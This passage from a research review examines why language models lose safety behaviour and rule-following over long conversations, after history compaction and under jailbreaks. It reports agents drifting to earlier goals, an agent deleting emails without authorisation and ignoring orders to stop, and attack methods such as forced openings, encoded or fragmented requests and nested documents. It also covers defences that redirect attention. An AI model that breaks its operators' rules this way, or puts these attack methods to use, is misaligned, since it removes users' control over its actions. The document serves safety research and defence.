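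Simple dilution wouldn't produce these steps. A model's own words lengthen the input just as its partner's do, so the prompt's weight should fall steadily as a reply grows. It can stay level only if the new words get very low attention scores, or if the prompt's score rises enough relative to other text to compensate. Li and colleagues suggest a geometric reason. In a simplified model, a chatbot's own text stays within a narrow region of its activation space, while a partner's text can add new directions that compete with the prompt.

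The attention evidence is thin. Li and colleagues took it from 12 conversations and a single attention head, in a different model from the one whose drift they measured in the 200 conversations. They say it shows only that drift and falling attention occur together. They also tested the cause more directly by trying to raise attention to the system prompt with a method called split-softmax.

### Bans that fade while requirements hold

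Newer models can stop following one kind of rule while still following another. Gamage had 12 models act as agents debugging a web application. On the second turn, each agent read a policy file with eight formatting rules, three on what every reply must contain and five on what it must avoid. Between turns 5 and 25, the user asked for a detailed report on the fault, and this request tested all eight rules at once.

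Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points 73 per cent of the time at turn 5 and 33 per cent at turn 16, but it included the required incident number every time. Gamage found the same difference between the ban and the requirement in two of the three other models with separate results for each rule. The third, Gemma 4 31B, broke almost no rules at any point in the conversation, so a transformer can keep following its rules at these lengths.

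Gamage attributes the failures to attention dilution but did not measure attention, and the study's control points more to distraction. In one condition, the agent also received descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens in all. These raised the failure rate by 12.7 percentage points in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7.3 points in Llama 3.3 70B. Gamage then replaced them with descriptions of 20 neutral monitoring tools. By Gamage's estimate, the content of the cloud descriptions accounted for 62 to 100 per cent of the increase, which leaves at most 38 per cent for length. The neutral descriptions were longer by about 2,800 tokens in total, so the control should not have understated the effect of length. Gamage did not run this control on Mistral or the other models with the clearest asymmetry.

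The asymmetry may arise because models copy their own earlier replies, though Gamage did not test this. Every reply that includes the incident number gives the next reply an example to follow. A reply without bullet points doesn't show that they are banned, and once a reply includes a bulleted list, the history contains an example of breaking the ban.

These were formatting rules, and Gamage says nobody has yet tested whether bans on disclosing passwords or customer data fade at the same rate.

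### Copying an earlier goal

Researchers call it *goal drift* when an agent departs from its assigned objective. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied it with four models from 2024 that managed a simulated share portfolio. In the system prompt, they told the agent to minimise carbon emissions, but to pursue profit first as a temporary step. The agent then had to notice when the profit phase was over, sell its polluting shares and buy cleaner ones.

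They measured drift in purchases by comparing each run with a baseline run in which the agent pursued its real goal from the start:

$$\text{drift} = \phi_{\text{baseline}} - \phi_{\text{run}},$$

where $\phi$ is the share of the available budget that the agent put into shares that fit the goal. If that share is 80 per cent in the baseline and 60 per cent after a profit phase, the drift is 0.2. A second score measured how many of the old, polluting shares the agent failed to sell.

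All four models drifted more after longer profit phases. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely drifted after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens. The agents generally drifted more in what they failed to sell than in what they bought.

A longer profit phase makes the context longer and adds more examples of the agent pursuing profit. To separate these effects, Arike and colleagues replaced the whole phase with one message of equal length that repeated a single token. Drift was much lower and rose only slightly with length, though Claude 3.5 Haiku still failed to sell its old shares. A repeated token may be unusually easy to ignore, but this is still good evidence that distance from the system prompt wasn't the main cause of the drift.

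Arike and colleagues next kept the user's messages and replaced the agent's replies with random strings. The more random strings in the history, the more the agents drifted, which suggests that models imitate what they appear to have done before. However, an agent that answers in gibberish places no trades, which is scored as maximum drift. The result therefore shows that models copy the form of earlier replies, but not that they copy the goal behind them. Arike and colleagues call their evidence for imitation suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

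In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the trading test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. The agents had to pursue profit for 30 steps despite messages urging them to consider the environment, and none of the newer models drifted noticeably. The researchers then had each model take over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had drifted for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and the version of Gemini without extended reasoning drifted further from the goal. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently went back to pursuing profit.

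Both kinds of history had the same number of steps, so the difference must come mainly from their content. Some of the measured drift may be left over from GPT-4o mini's purchases, which the new agent had to sell. But those purchases can't explain why Qwen and Gemini made the portfolio worse.

In another test, each agent continued from its own history. After an agent had pursued profit for 15 steps, the researchers rewrote its system prompt to ask for low emissions instead. Qwen3-235B and the non-reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The system prompt no longer contained the old goal, so the agents could have learned it only from the record of what they had been doing.

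Menon and colleagues found more drift when the earlier phase lasted 32 steps instead of 16. But the extra steps also contained 16 more examples of the old goal, so the increase could be due to length, imitation or both. The task also matters, since most of the same models recovered from a drifted history in a simulation of a hospital emergency room.

Confusion about whose instructions take priority doesn't explain the pattern well either. Qwen3-235B was among the models most prone to drift, even though it followed the system prompt more often than most of the others when a user's message openly contradicted that prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually followed the user in such conflicts, but it reliably switched goals when the system prompt changed.

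An early lapse would be more dangerous than a long log if the engineer's agent imitated its own past actions. If it deleted a few temporary files without asking and she didn't object, its history would contain examples of deleting without asking, which it could then follow.

### What OpenAI says about long conversations

Long conversations can also weaken behaviour that a model learned in training. OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT may correctly point a user to a crisis line when they first mention suicidal intent, but after many messages give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

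The statement is good evidence that the problem occurs in a widely used product, but it includes no failure rates or explanation of the cause. Dilution could have weakened the influence of the user's first disclosure. The model could also have been imitating its own earlier replies, if these had gradually become less careful.

Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) described a test built from long conversations chosen because they were likely to cause failures. OpenAI estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95 per cent reliable in these conversations. By then it was also redirecting some sensitive conversations to safer models and reminding users to take breaks during long sessions.

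Another change helps ChatGPT connect a request with much earlier warning signs. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), a separate model now writes "safety summaries", short notes on earlier signs of serious danger. ChatGPT can use these in later conversations, which don't include the original messages. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to use such context better. In difficult tests within a single long conversation, safe responses improved by 50 per cent for suicide and self-harm and by 16 per cent for harm to others.

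OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so we can't easily tell how large these gains are. An improvement of 50 per cent could mean a rise from 20 to 30 per cent or from 60 to 90. Within a single conversation, the earlier messages are normally still in the input, so much of the gain may come from training rather than the notes. If so, some of the weakness in long conversations came from a gap in training that OpenAI was able to partly close, as Google DeepMind did with its probes for long prompts.

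### When the summary leaves out the rule

Sometimes a model breaks a rule because the rule is no longer in its input. In one documented case, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*, an agent "reportedly tried" to delete Summer Yue's emails. The entry attributes to Yue the explanation that compaction had removed her instruction. An instruction to "be proactive" left in the agent's files may have been a second cause. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue as saying that she had earlier removed every such instruction she could find, but might have missed something.

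Wang and colleagues re-created the situation with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They told an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to delete any until instructed, and compacted its history at 100,000 tokens. They then sent a message such as "continue", which did not authorise any deletions. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions, so 100,000 tokens of history had not been enough to make it break the rule. After compaction, it deleted emails in 30 sessions.

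The summary kept the rule in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions (8 per cent) and in 28 of the 75 where the summary had lost the rule (37 per cent).

However, losing the rule wasn't the whole problem, because the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions when Wang and colleagues restated it in the first message after compaction. The context was now short and the rule was recent, so dilution is an unlikely cause. In one session they describe, the summary had changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional mail and spam, which conflicted with the restated rule. Something similar may have happened to Yue. In the screenshot Willison describes, the agent's notes were about looping "until we clear everything old", and it carried on despite three orders to stop.

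Chen separated the loss of a rule from the effect of length more directly. With the rule in view, none of seven models broke it. After compaction, they broke it in 30 per cent of trials. Chen then ran three versions of the test on one model, GLM-5.1:

- With the rule in an uncompacted history of 5,900 tokens, it never broke the rule.
- With a summary that left the rule out, it broke the rule 60 per cent of the time.
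- With the same summary and the rule put back, it never broke the rule.

The shorter input was less safe because it no longer contained the rule. Chen's result shows that an agent can lose its rules even in a short session, but a history of 5,900 tokens is too short to exclude dilution in much longer ones.

The model that writes the summary can matter more than the model that acts on it. GLM-5.1 broke rules 7 per cent of the time after reading its own summaries and 53 per cent of the time after reading DeepSeek's. The kind of rule also mattered. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for rules specific to an organisation, such as a spending limit. The rise was only 6 points for norms such as not disclosing personal data, which models learn in training and a summary therefore can't delete.

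Stronger agents lose rules in the same way. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a task with three rules against cheating: don't copy the reference program, don't use the internet, and write an original program. On average, the first summary of the session left out about one of the three rules and the tenth left out about two, even though the software explicitly prompted for a summary that kept constraints. Dropped rules rarely come back because each summary builds on the one before. Across all summaries, GPT-5.3-Codex lost an average of 2.73 of the three rules and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 0.51.

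Yet compacting more often barely changed how well Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did their tasks. Agents can reread their files to recover the state of the work, but the rules were only in the conversation, so an operator who looked only at task scores would not notice that the rules had been lost.

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions and found that summaries kept 81 per cent of users' constraints. When Wang and colleagues inserted rules into histories of 100,000 tokens, summaries kept an average of only 17 per cent, but those histories were often stitched together from unrelated conversations, which may have made the rules look irrelevant. The summaries of real sessions still lost 37 per cent of instructions about what not to do or touch, compared with 6 per cent of descriptions of what to build.

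Even when an agent loses a rule and breaks it, the loss may not be the cause. In the cheating test, agents had started to cheat before the first compaction. Salle and colleagues point out that breaking a rule could instead lead to its loss, since an agent that is already breaking it may have little reason to repeat it in a summary.

Length may still contribute to displacement at an earlier stage, when a model reads the history to summarise it. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, the best summarisers kept about 90 per cent of rules from histories of 10,000 tokens, but the rate fell as the histories grew to 100,000. Dilution could explain this, because the rule was a smaller share of what the summariser read. But the summaries stayed about the same length, so there was also less room for each part of a longer history. Space clearly matters, because the share of rules that survived fell from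 88 to 23 per cent when Chen cut the summary's word limit from 300 to 15. An experimenter could test for dilution by letting the summary grow in proportion to the history and checking whether rules still go missing.

### A shorter input that is less safe

Shortening an input can weaken safety even when its meaning is preserved. Nguyen and Lin (2026), in *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?*, studied compression by an encoder, a trained network that turns text into a set of vectors rather than a written summary. The chat model receives these vectors in place of the text. Developers normally use such encoders on long documents and leave the user's request as text, but Nguyen and Lin compressed the whole request, with no surrounding text, to test whether the model would still refuse it.

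The experiments used harmful requests from two public collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, and tested two encoders. ICAE always produces the same number of vectors, while ARC-Encoder produces a number that varies with the length of the text.

| Model and encoder | HarmBench refusals, as text (%) | HarmBench refusals, compressed (%) | AdvBench refusals, as text (%) | AdvBench refusals, compressed (%) |
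|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.2, ICAE | 57.5 | 16.5 | 62.7 | 20.4 |
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, ICAE | 99.0 | 77.0 | 99.6 | 91.0 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, ARC | 84.0 | 47.5 | 93.5 | 70.2 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3, ARC | 28.5 | 23.5 | 42.9 | 31.5 |

Compressing the request reduced refusals in every case, so length can't be the only cause of weaker refusals. ICAE's fixed set of vectors may not be shorter than a one-sentence request, but refusals also fell with ARC-Encoder, which shortens the text by merging tokens. Dilution can't explain the result either, because there was no other text to compete with the request.

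Nguyen and Lin attribute this to the encoders' training, which rewards preserving a text's content but not the features that trigger a refusal. In Mistral-7B v0.2 and LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, the signal along the refusal direction was strongly positive for harmful requests that the models refused as text, but negative when the same requests were compressed.

That can't be the full explanation, because LLaMA-2-7B-Chat still refused 77 per cent of the compressed HarmBench requests. Nguyen and Lin found the refusal direction using ordinary text, so it may measure refusal less accurately when the model reads vectors. They also counted refusals rather than useful answers to harmful requests, so the fall in refusals may overstate the increase in danger.

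The chat models had learned to refuse requests written in words, and compressed requests were as unfamiliar to them as very long inputs are to a filter trained on short ones. Most agent software compacts a history into ordinary text, which the model's safety training covers. An agent may therefore refuse a harmful request in a summary as reliably as it would have refused the original, if the summary still makes the harm clear.

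## What else could explain these failures?

Some jailbreaks add only a sentence to the harmful request, and one kind leaves the input unchanged. Dilution can't explain why these work. The same causes that make them work may also explain some of the failures in long inputs.

### Conflicting goals and narrow training

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two explanations that researchers still use. The first, *competing objectives*, is that a model's training goals conflict. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can write a prompt in which refusing would mean disobeying an instruction or breaking off a text unnaturally. The second, *mismatched generalisation*, is that safety training covers far fewer kinds of input than the rest of a model's training, so the model can answer a request in a form it never learned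 to refuse.

Wei and colleagues tested competing objectives on GPT-4 with 32 harmful requests. The model complied with 22 per cent of them when told to open its reply with an agreeable phrase, compared with 6 per cent when told to open with a plain greeting. It complied with 25 per cent when given rules against the usual wording of refusals, and with none when the researchers reversed those rules. The reversed rules were about as long as the originals, so the amount of text can't explain the difference.

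To test mismatched generalisation, Wei and colleagues wrote requests in a standard text encoding and added one sentence of instructions. GPT-4 complied with 34 per cent of the requests and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 with 38 per cent, although the encoded request made up most of the input. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with only 3 per cent, mostly because it couldn't read the encoding. Dilution does not explain why the more capable models were easier to attack this way. Wei and colleagues also count translation into another language as an attack that exploits mismatched generalisation, and a translated request is not diluted either.

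Another of their attacks surrounds the harmful request with unrelated ones, and it worked on 44 per cent of requests to GPT-4. They count this as mismatched generalisation too, but dilution or distraction would explain it just as well. Most of the padding experiments also fit either explanation. If developers do nearly all their safety training on short inputs, a long input is unfamiliar, and a model may fail to refuse even if it attends closely to the request. Hadeliya and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar length may also explain why Grok 4 Fast did so badly with long padding.

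The best causal evidence for competing objectives comes from an experiment that keeps the text the same. In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, two 7-billion-parameter models complied much more often when an instruction that encouraged them to continue came just after the user's message instead of inside it. This attack worked on 26 per cent of one set of requests to LLaMA-2-7B-Chat. Multiplying the output of three attention heads that support refusal by five lowered the rate to 16 per cent, and doing the same to three heads that support continuing raised it to 63 per cent. The researchers cut replies off at 32 tokens, so these rates describe how the replies began, not whether the model finished them.

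### Refusals that depend on the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training mostly changes how a reply begins. They call this shallow safety alignment. The probability of a harmful reply is a product:

$$P(\text{harmful reply}) = P(\text{harmful opening}) \times P(\text{harmful rest} \mid \text{harmful opening}).$$

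Training can make harmful replies rare by reducing only the probability that the model starts one. For example, if the model starts a harmful reply with probability 0.001 and continues it 90 per cent of the time, fewer than one request in a thousand gets a harmful reply. But an attacker who can force the harmful opening still succeeds 90 per cent of the time.

Qi and colleagues compared two models before and after chat training and found that their predictions of harmful answers differed most in the first few tokens. When they started the base models' replies with the opening words of a refusal, harmful replies fell from 68.6 to 2.1 per cent in Llama-2-7B and from 85.4 to 1.0 per cent in Gemma-7B, so a few words can produce much of the apparent effect of safety training.

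Forcing Llama-2-7B-Chat to start its reply with the first five tokens of a harmful answer made it give harmful replies 42.1 per cent of the time. Five tokens dilute a request very little. In the single-cue formula, adding five neutral tokens to 100 lowers the weight of a cue with a lead of 5 from 0.60 to 0.59. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) found that forced openings still work reliably on recent open-weight models.

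One attack adds nothing to the input and changes only the settings that control how randomly a model picks each next token. With enough variation, some replies start without a refusal and continue from there. In Qi and colleagues' tests, this attack succeeded on 54.9 per cent of 330 harmful requests. The strong form of the dilution hypothesis cannot explain these failures.

Qi and colleagues then trained the model on ordinary harmless tasks and on 256 examples in which a reply starts harmfully but turns into a refusal. The table shows how often attacks succeeded before and after this training.

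| Attack | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Forced opening, 5 tokens | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| Forced opening, 40 tokens | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Changed sampling settings | 54.9 | 11.3 |
| Optimised string added to the request | 36.5 | 18.4 |

The training nearly eliminated the forced-opening attack but only halved the success of optimised strings. Shallow alignment may therefore be only part of the reason these strings work, which would fit the evidence that they capture attention. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) also links deeper alignment to safety. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of a reply, its training method suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method did, and the resulting models resisted forced openings better.

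A model may recognise the harm even while it continues a harmful reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that an internal signal of harm, which the researchers read at marker tokens they inserted, became clearer further into the reply. The growing text did not dilute this signal, but that text was harmful and so kept adding safety cues.

Shallow alignment could also explain failures with padding, if padding makes the model slightly less likely to begin with a refusal. A researcher could test this by giving padded requests to a model trained on short examples of responses that begin harmfully and then change to a refusal. If the model starts to comply but then refuses, the weakness is in how refusals work, not only in how much attention the request gets.

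### Harmful aims that a model has to infer

Fu and colleagues also split each of the 100 openly harmful requests in their long-text tests into two, three or four fragments. No fragment stated the whole request, and the final instruction was neutral, so the model had to work out the aim by combining the fragments. The model received the fragments either alone or scattered through books. As before, a response counted as unsafe only if it fully carried out the request.

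The table compares the percentage of safe responses for whole requests and for fragments, averaged over the three ways of splitting them.

| Model | Whole request, 64,000 tokens | Fragments alone | Fragments, 16,000 tokens | Fragments, 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 85 | 71 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 81 | 60 | 52 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 98 | 91 | 58 | 40 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 100 | 44 | 64 | 60 |
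| Gemini 3 Pro | 96 | 35 | 15 | 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91 | 8 | 19 | 22 |
| Average of all 15 | 95 | 56 | 43 | 42 |

Even with no padding, models were on average 44 percentage points less safe with fragments than with whole requests. The gap was 53 points at 16,000 tokens and no larger at 64,000. Dilution could explain the 9-point increase, but not the 44-point gap that existed without padding.

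The average hides large differences between models. GPT-oss-120b lost 51 points between the shortest and longest inputs, as we might expect from dilution. Qwen3-Next-80B and Gemini 2.5 Flash became safer, possibly because they more often failed to produce a complete answer.

It's also unclear what dilution would mean here, because the input contains no complete harmful request that could lose attention. More than half of the sets included at least one fragment that hinted at harm, but the model still had to infer the full aim and then judge it. Fu and colleagues argue that models are better at refusing explicit harm than harm they have to infer.

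The simplest alternative explanation is a general loss of ability, as happened to Grok with long padding. To check for this, Fu and colleagues gave three models harmless aims, split into fragments in the same way as the harmful ones. Gemini 3 Flash worked out at least 95 per cent of the harmless aims at every length. Yet with 64,000 tokens, it was safe in only 2 per cent of the cases where a harmful aim was split into two or three fragments. It could still find and combine the fragments, so a general loss of ability can't explain its failures.

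Three further results show where dilution does and doesn't fit:

- **Spacing:** Keeping the fragments side by side made GPT-oss-120b safe 86 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent when they were spread out. Their share of the input was the same, so dilution can't explain the difference. But even side by side, the rate fell from 92 per cent at 1,000 tokens to 79 per cent at 16,000, which dilution could explain. Spacing made almost no difference to the smaller GPT-oss-20b.
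- **Reasoning:** With 64,000 tokens of input, setting GPT-oss-120b to high instead of low reasoning effort raised its safe responses from 12 to 63 per cent. The extra reasoning added text, but it also gave the model more opportunity to judge what it had pieced together.
- **A reminder:** A system prompt asking the model to consider whether the combined information was harmful raised GPT-oss-20b's safe responses from 40 to 95 per cent with four fragments and 64,000 tokens. The reminder was a tiny share of the input and far from the reply, so dilution and distance should both have weakened it. The reminder also had a cost for some models. GPT-5.2 went from refusing 2 per cent of sensitive but harmless requests to refusing 13 per cent.

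### Models that can revise their replies

Most language models write one token at a time and can't revise earlier ones. A diffusion language model starts with a reply made entirely of blanks and fills them in over many steps, using the text on both sides of each blank. He, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context* that these models resist many attacks designed for ordinary ones. Optimised attack strings worked 16 per cent of the time on LLaDA-1.5, an open diffusion model, compared with about 50 per cent on Llama-3-8B in an earlier study. Agreeable phrases sometimes appeared in early steps, but refusals often replaced them later.

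LLaDA-1.5's resistance fits shallow alignment, because a harmful opening matters less if the model can still replace it. Diffusion models also use attention, so dilution alone doesn't explain why the same kind of attack works less well on them. But LLaDA-1.5 and Llama-3-8B also differ in their training. He and colleagues made LLaDA-1.5 fill in its reply from left to right in this test, so its resistance didn't come from writing in a different order.

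Nesting the harmful request in a structured document for the model to complete mostly removed the resistance. On 100 requests, the success rate rose from 10 per cent for the plain request to 87 per cent for the nested one on LLaDA-1.5, and from zero to 33 per cent on Dream, another diffusion model. An older attack that combined nesting with rewording succeeded 64 per cent of the time on LLaDA-1.5, compared with 10 per cent for rewording alone. In a small manual test, nesting also worked on 5 of 10 requests to Google's Gemini Diffusion.

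He and colleagues explain the original resistance with a simple assumption about each step:

$$D_{t-1} \le \alpha_t D_t,$$

where $D_t$ is the probability that the reply is unsafe with $t$ steps left and $\alpha_t$ is less than 1. If $\alpha_t$ were 0.9 at each of 32 steps, a reply that was certain to be unsafe at the start would have at most a 3 per cent chance of ending up unsafe. For nested requests, the product of all the $\alpha_t$ stayed close to 1.

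That measurement doesn't explain why nesting works. He et al. estimate each $\alpha_t$ as $D_{t-1}/D_t$, so multiplying the estimates cancels everything except the first $D$ divided by the last. A product close to 1 is just another way of saying that the replies stayed unsafe.

Other explanations are at least as plausible as dilution of the request by the surrounding document. Completing the document may conflict with refusing the request, or safety training may have included few requests in this form. To isolate the effect of dilution, a researcher would have to replace the document with neutral text of the same length.

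### What each explanation predicts

The table leaves out learning from harmful examples and confusion about roles, which apply to narrower groups of attacks.

| Explanation | Effect of neutral padding | Can an attack with little added text work? | What should restore safety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilution | Safety falls as the cue's share shrinks | No | More attention to the cue |
| Competing objectives | Little | Yes, if refusing conflicts with another goal | Removing the conflict |
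| Mismatched generalisation | Safety falls at lengths that safety training left out | Yes, if the request has an unfamiliar form | Safety training on such inputs |
| Shallow alignment | Safety falls if padding changes how the reply begins | Yes, if it changes the opening | Training to recover partway through a reply |
| Failure to judge inferred aims | Little, if the request is explicit | Yes, if the request is in pieces | Judging the combined aim before answering |
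| General loss of ability | Harmless tasks suffer as much as safety | No | Better handling of long inputs |

Short attacks rule out dilution as the cause of most jailbreaks, but they don't show how much dilution contributes when the input is long. The closest alternative explanation for failures on long inputs is mismatched generalisation, because it also predicts that safety falls as padding grows.

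### Narrow training as the deeper cause

Both explanations could be right, with dilution as the proximate cause of the failure and narrow training as the deeper one. Training determines how large a lead an attention head gives a harmful request. If developers train a model to refuse only in inputs of about 100 tokens, a lead of 5 may be enough, and nothing in the training pushes it much higher. Among 10,000 tokens, that lead gives the request a weight of only 0.015.

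Models may learn refusal narrowly. Refusal training teaches a model to give almost the same short reply to many different requests. In tests reported in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), models learned a fixed refusal about as quickly as a fixed reply unrelated to safety, within roughly 100 training steps. The paper argues that later training can easily overwrite behaviour learned this way. Such behaviour may also depend heavily on the kind and length of input used in training.

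Training on longer inputs helps. *LongSafety: Enhance Safety for Long-Context LLMs* (2024), which is separate from the LongSafety benchmark by Lu and colleagues, trained models on about 17,000 safety examples averaging 40,900 tokens. This made the models safer with both long and short inputs, and the paper found that short safety examples were not an adequate substitute. Google DeepMind's probes improved similarly when retrained on long prompts. These results support narrow training as a cause of the failures, but they don't show whether it causes them through dilution. The longer examples may have taught the models to give harmful requests more attention, or to refuse even when a request gets little attention.

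An experiment could separate these possibilities by training three copies of one model. The *short copy* would learn to refuse harmful requests sent alone. The *long copy* would learn from the same requests and refusals, but with 40,000 tokens of neutral text around each request. The *control copy* would learn from the short refusals plus harmless tasks in long inputs, so that it had training on long inputs but not on refusing in them. The researcher would then give each copy new padded inputs and measure how often it refuses and how much attention it gives to the request.

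If the control copy refused as often as the long copy, models would need only more practice with long inputs, not special safety training. If only the long copy refused, but it gave the request no more attention than the short copy did, narrow training would have caused the failures, but not through dilution.

If only the long copy refused and it also gave the request more attention, the researcher would lower that attention to the short copy's level without changing the text. If the refusals then disappeared, dilution would be the immediate cause and narrow training the underlying one. Testing the long copy again with 160,000 tokens would show whether the repair extends to that length. The request's lead in attention score would have to grow by another 1.39 to keep its weight the same.

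## Can attention be turned back to the safety cue?

Researchers have changed how models distribute their attention and made them resist more jailbreaks, follow their system prompts for longer and ignore more injected instructions. But they have tested these remedies mostly on short inputs, where dilution is weak, so the results are better evidence that distraction causes safety failures than that dilution does.

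### Sharpening attention within the prompt

Hu and colleagues, who described attention slipping, also built a defence against it called attention sharpening. It lowers the softmax temperature $T$ for the prompt below its normal value of 1. The new weight of prompt token $i$ is

$$\alpha'_i = A\,\frac{e^{s_i/T}}{e^{s_1/T} + \dots + e^{s_n/T}},$$

where $A$ is the total weight that the head gave the prompt's $n$ tokens before sharpening. Keeping $A$ fixed means that the method moves attention around within the prompt but takes none from the reply the model has written so far.

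The researchers used four kinds of attack on 100 harmful requests and tested only with the prompts that had succeeded. To check whether answers to ordinary prompts got worse, they had GPT-4 compare each model's answers to 805 such prompts with those of an older OpenAI model.

| Model | Attacks that still succeeded (%) | Ordinary answers preferred, before (%) | Ordinary answers preferred, after (%) |
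|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 75 | 79.5 | 78.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53 | 79.1 | 76.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47 | 86.8 | 84.4 |
| Gemma2-9B | 28 | 87.1 | 84.4 |

Sharpening stopped about half of the attacks, with a small loss in quality. But the success rate without sharpening was 100 per cent only because of how Hu and colleagues chose the prompts. The models pick their words partly at random, so some attacks would probably have failed on a second try anyway, and the researchers don't report a repeat run without sharpening.

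It is also unclear why the attacks failed. A lower temperature helps a safety cue only in heads that already score it highest. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that attention may instead concentrate on the attack text, so that the model may miss the harmful request, and they count this as a second way of defeating the attack. Their success rate can't distinguish this from a refusal, because refusals and irrelevant replies both count as safe. They also don't report how much attention the request received after they lowered the temperature. The result therefore doesn't show that restoring attention to a request restores refusal.

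The defence still helped against one attacker who knew about it. New attack strings optimised against the sharpened models succeeded 34 per cent of the time on average at $T = 0.4$ and 23 per cent at $T = 0.2$, compared with 42 per cent without sharpening. Success fell most on models that had been easy to attack, such as Qwen (from 63 to 11 per cent). This attack uses gradients to improve its string, and gradients may be less informative when attention is close to all-or-nothing, so a different kind of attack might do better.

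None of the inputs were long, because the computer's memory limited even the attack with invented dialogues to eight dialogues. Sharpening helped some safety filters with long inputs, but we can't tell from this test whether it would also help a chatbot with them.

### Correcting selected heads as the reply begins

Li, Jiang and Wei (2025), in *DETAM*, reduced the risk of sharpening the wrong text by locating the request first. Their method has three steps:

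1. Find the heads that matter. For each head, they compare the average attention per token on the request, $A_P$, with that on the attack text, $A_T$, using the score $(A_P - A_T)/A_P$. They then select heads whose average score differs most between attacks the model resisted and attacks that succeeded.
2. Find the request. Given a new prompt, a language model states the user's core goal in at most 20 tokens, which identifies the words to boost.
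3. Boost those words fivefold in the selected heads, but only while the model writes its first few tokens. Refusals usually start within the first five, as the shallow-alignment account would lead us to expect.

Across five attacks on 100 harmful requests, the average success rate fell from 46.0 to 1.2 per cent in Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 81.8 to 4.0 per cent in Vicuna-13B, a model without specific safety training. An attack counted as a success if the reply contained no standard refusal phrase. With GPT-4o as a stricter judge, the rates fell from 31.8 to 0.8 per cent in Llama and from 61.6 to 2.2 per cent in Vicuna.

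The main drawback was that the model refused harmless requests. On XSTest, a set of safe prompts that sound dangerous, Llama-2's refusal rate rose from 32.0 to 66.4 per cent, but on a second set of such prompts it fell from 92.3 to 85.7 per cent. Since boosting the harmless XSTest requests made the model refuse more of them, some of the fall in jailbreaks may come from a general push towards refusal. Locating the request with a prompt also roughly doubles the running time.

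The choice of heads mattered less than the method suggests. In Llama-3-8B, one attack succeeded 96 per cent of the time without the defence, 22 per cent when the defence used random heads and 4 per cent when it used heads chosen on Llama-2. Extra attention to the request may help in almost any head, or disturbing almost any set of heads at the start of a reply may be enough to stop this attack. Boosting attention to harmless words in the same prompts could have tested the second explanation.

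Li and colleagues also tried DETAM on a model trained to obey any harmful request containing a secret trigger. The attack's success rate fell from 100 to 8 per cent. The trigger is too short to dilute a request much, so if DETAM's boost worked by restoring attention, it was countering distraction rather than dilution.

They report no test with long inputs or against an attacker who knows the defence. Such an attacker could try to make the step that locates the request pick the wrong text. The method also has no suitable text to boost when a harmful aim is split into innocent-looking fragments, as in the tests by Fu and colleagues.

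### Boosting an instruction

When the safety cue is a rule in the system prompt, software already knows where it is. In their 2024 study of instruction drift, Li and colleagues (a different group from DETAM's) proposed split-softmax, which raises a head's total weight on the system prompt, $\pi$, to a power $k$ between 0 and 1:

$$\pi' = \pi^k.$$

The method scales up the attention weights on all the prompt's tokens by the same factor and scales down the other weights so that the total is still 1. A smaller $k$ gives a stronger boost. With $k = 0.5$, a prompt's share of attention rises from 0.04 to 0.20.

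Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, mention two related methods. PASTA, from 2024, steers a small set of heads towards text that a user has marked by shrinking their attention weights on the unmarked text. InstABoost, from 2025, enlarges the attention weights on instruction tokens. After rescaling, both methods follow the same formula, in which a multiplier $m$ favours the chosen text. Chen and colleagues' boost to harmful passages in safety filters also follows this formula.

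As the context grows, a fixed multiplier offsets less of the dilution than a power does. With $m = 6$, the multiplier also raises a weight of 0.04 to 0.20. But if ten times as much neutral text cuts the original weight to about 0.004, the multiplier raises it only to 0.024, while split-softmax with $k = 0.5$ raises it to 0.064. When the original weight is small, a hundredfold increase in neutral text reduces the split-softmax weight here only about tenfold.

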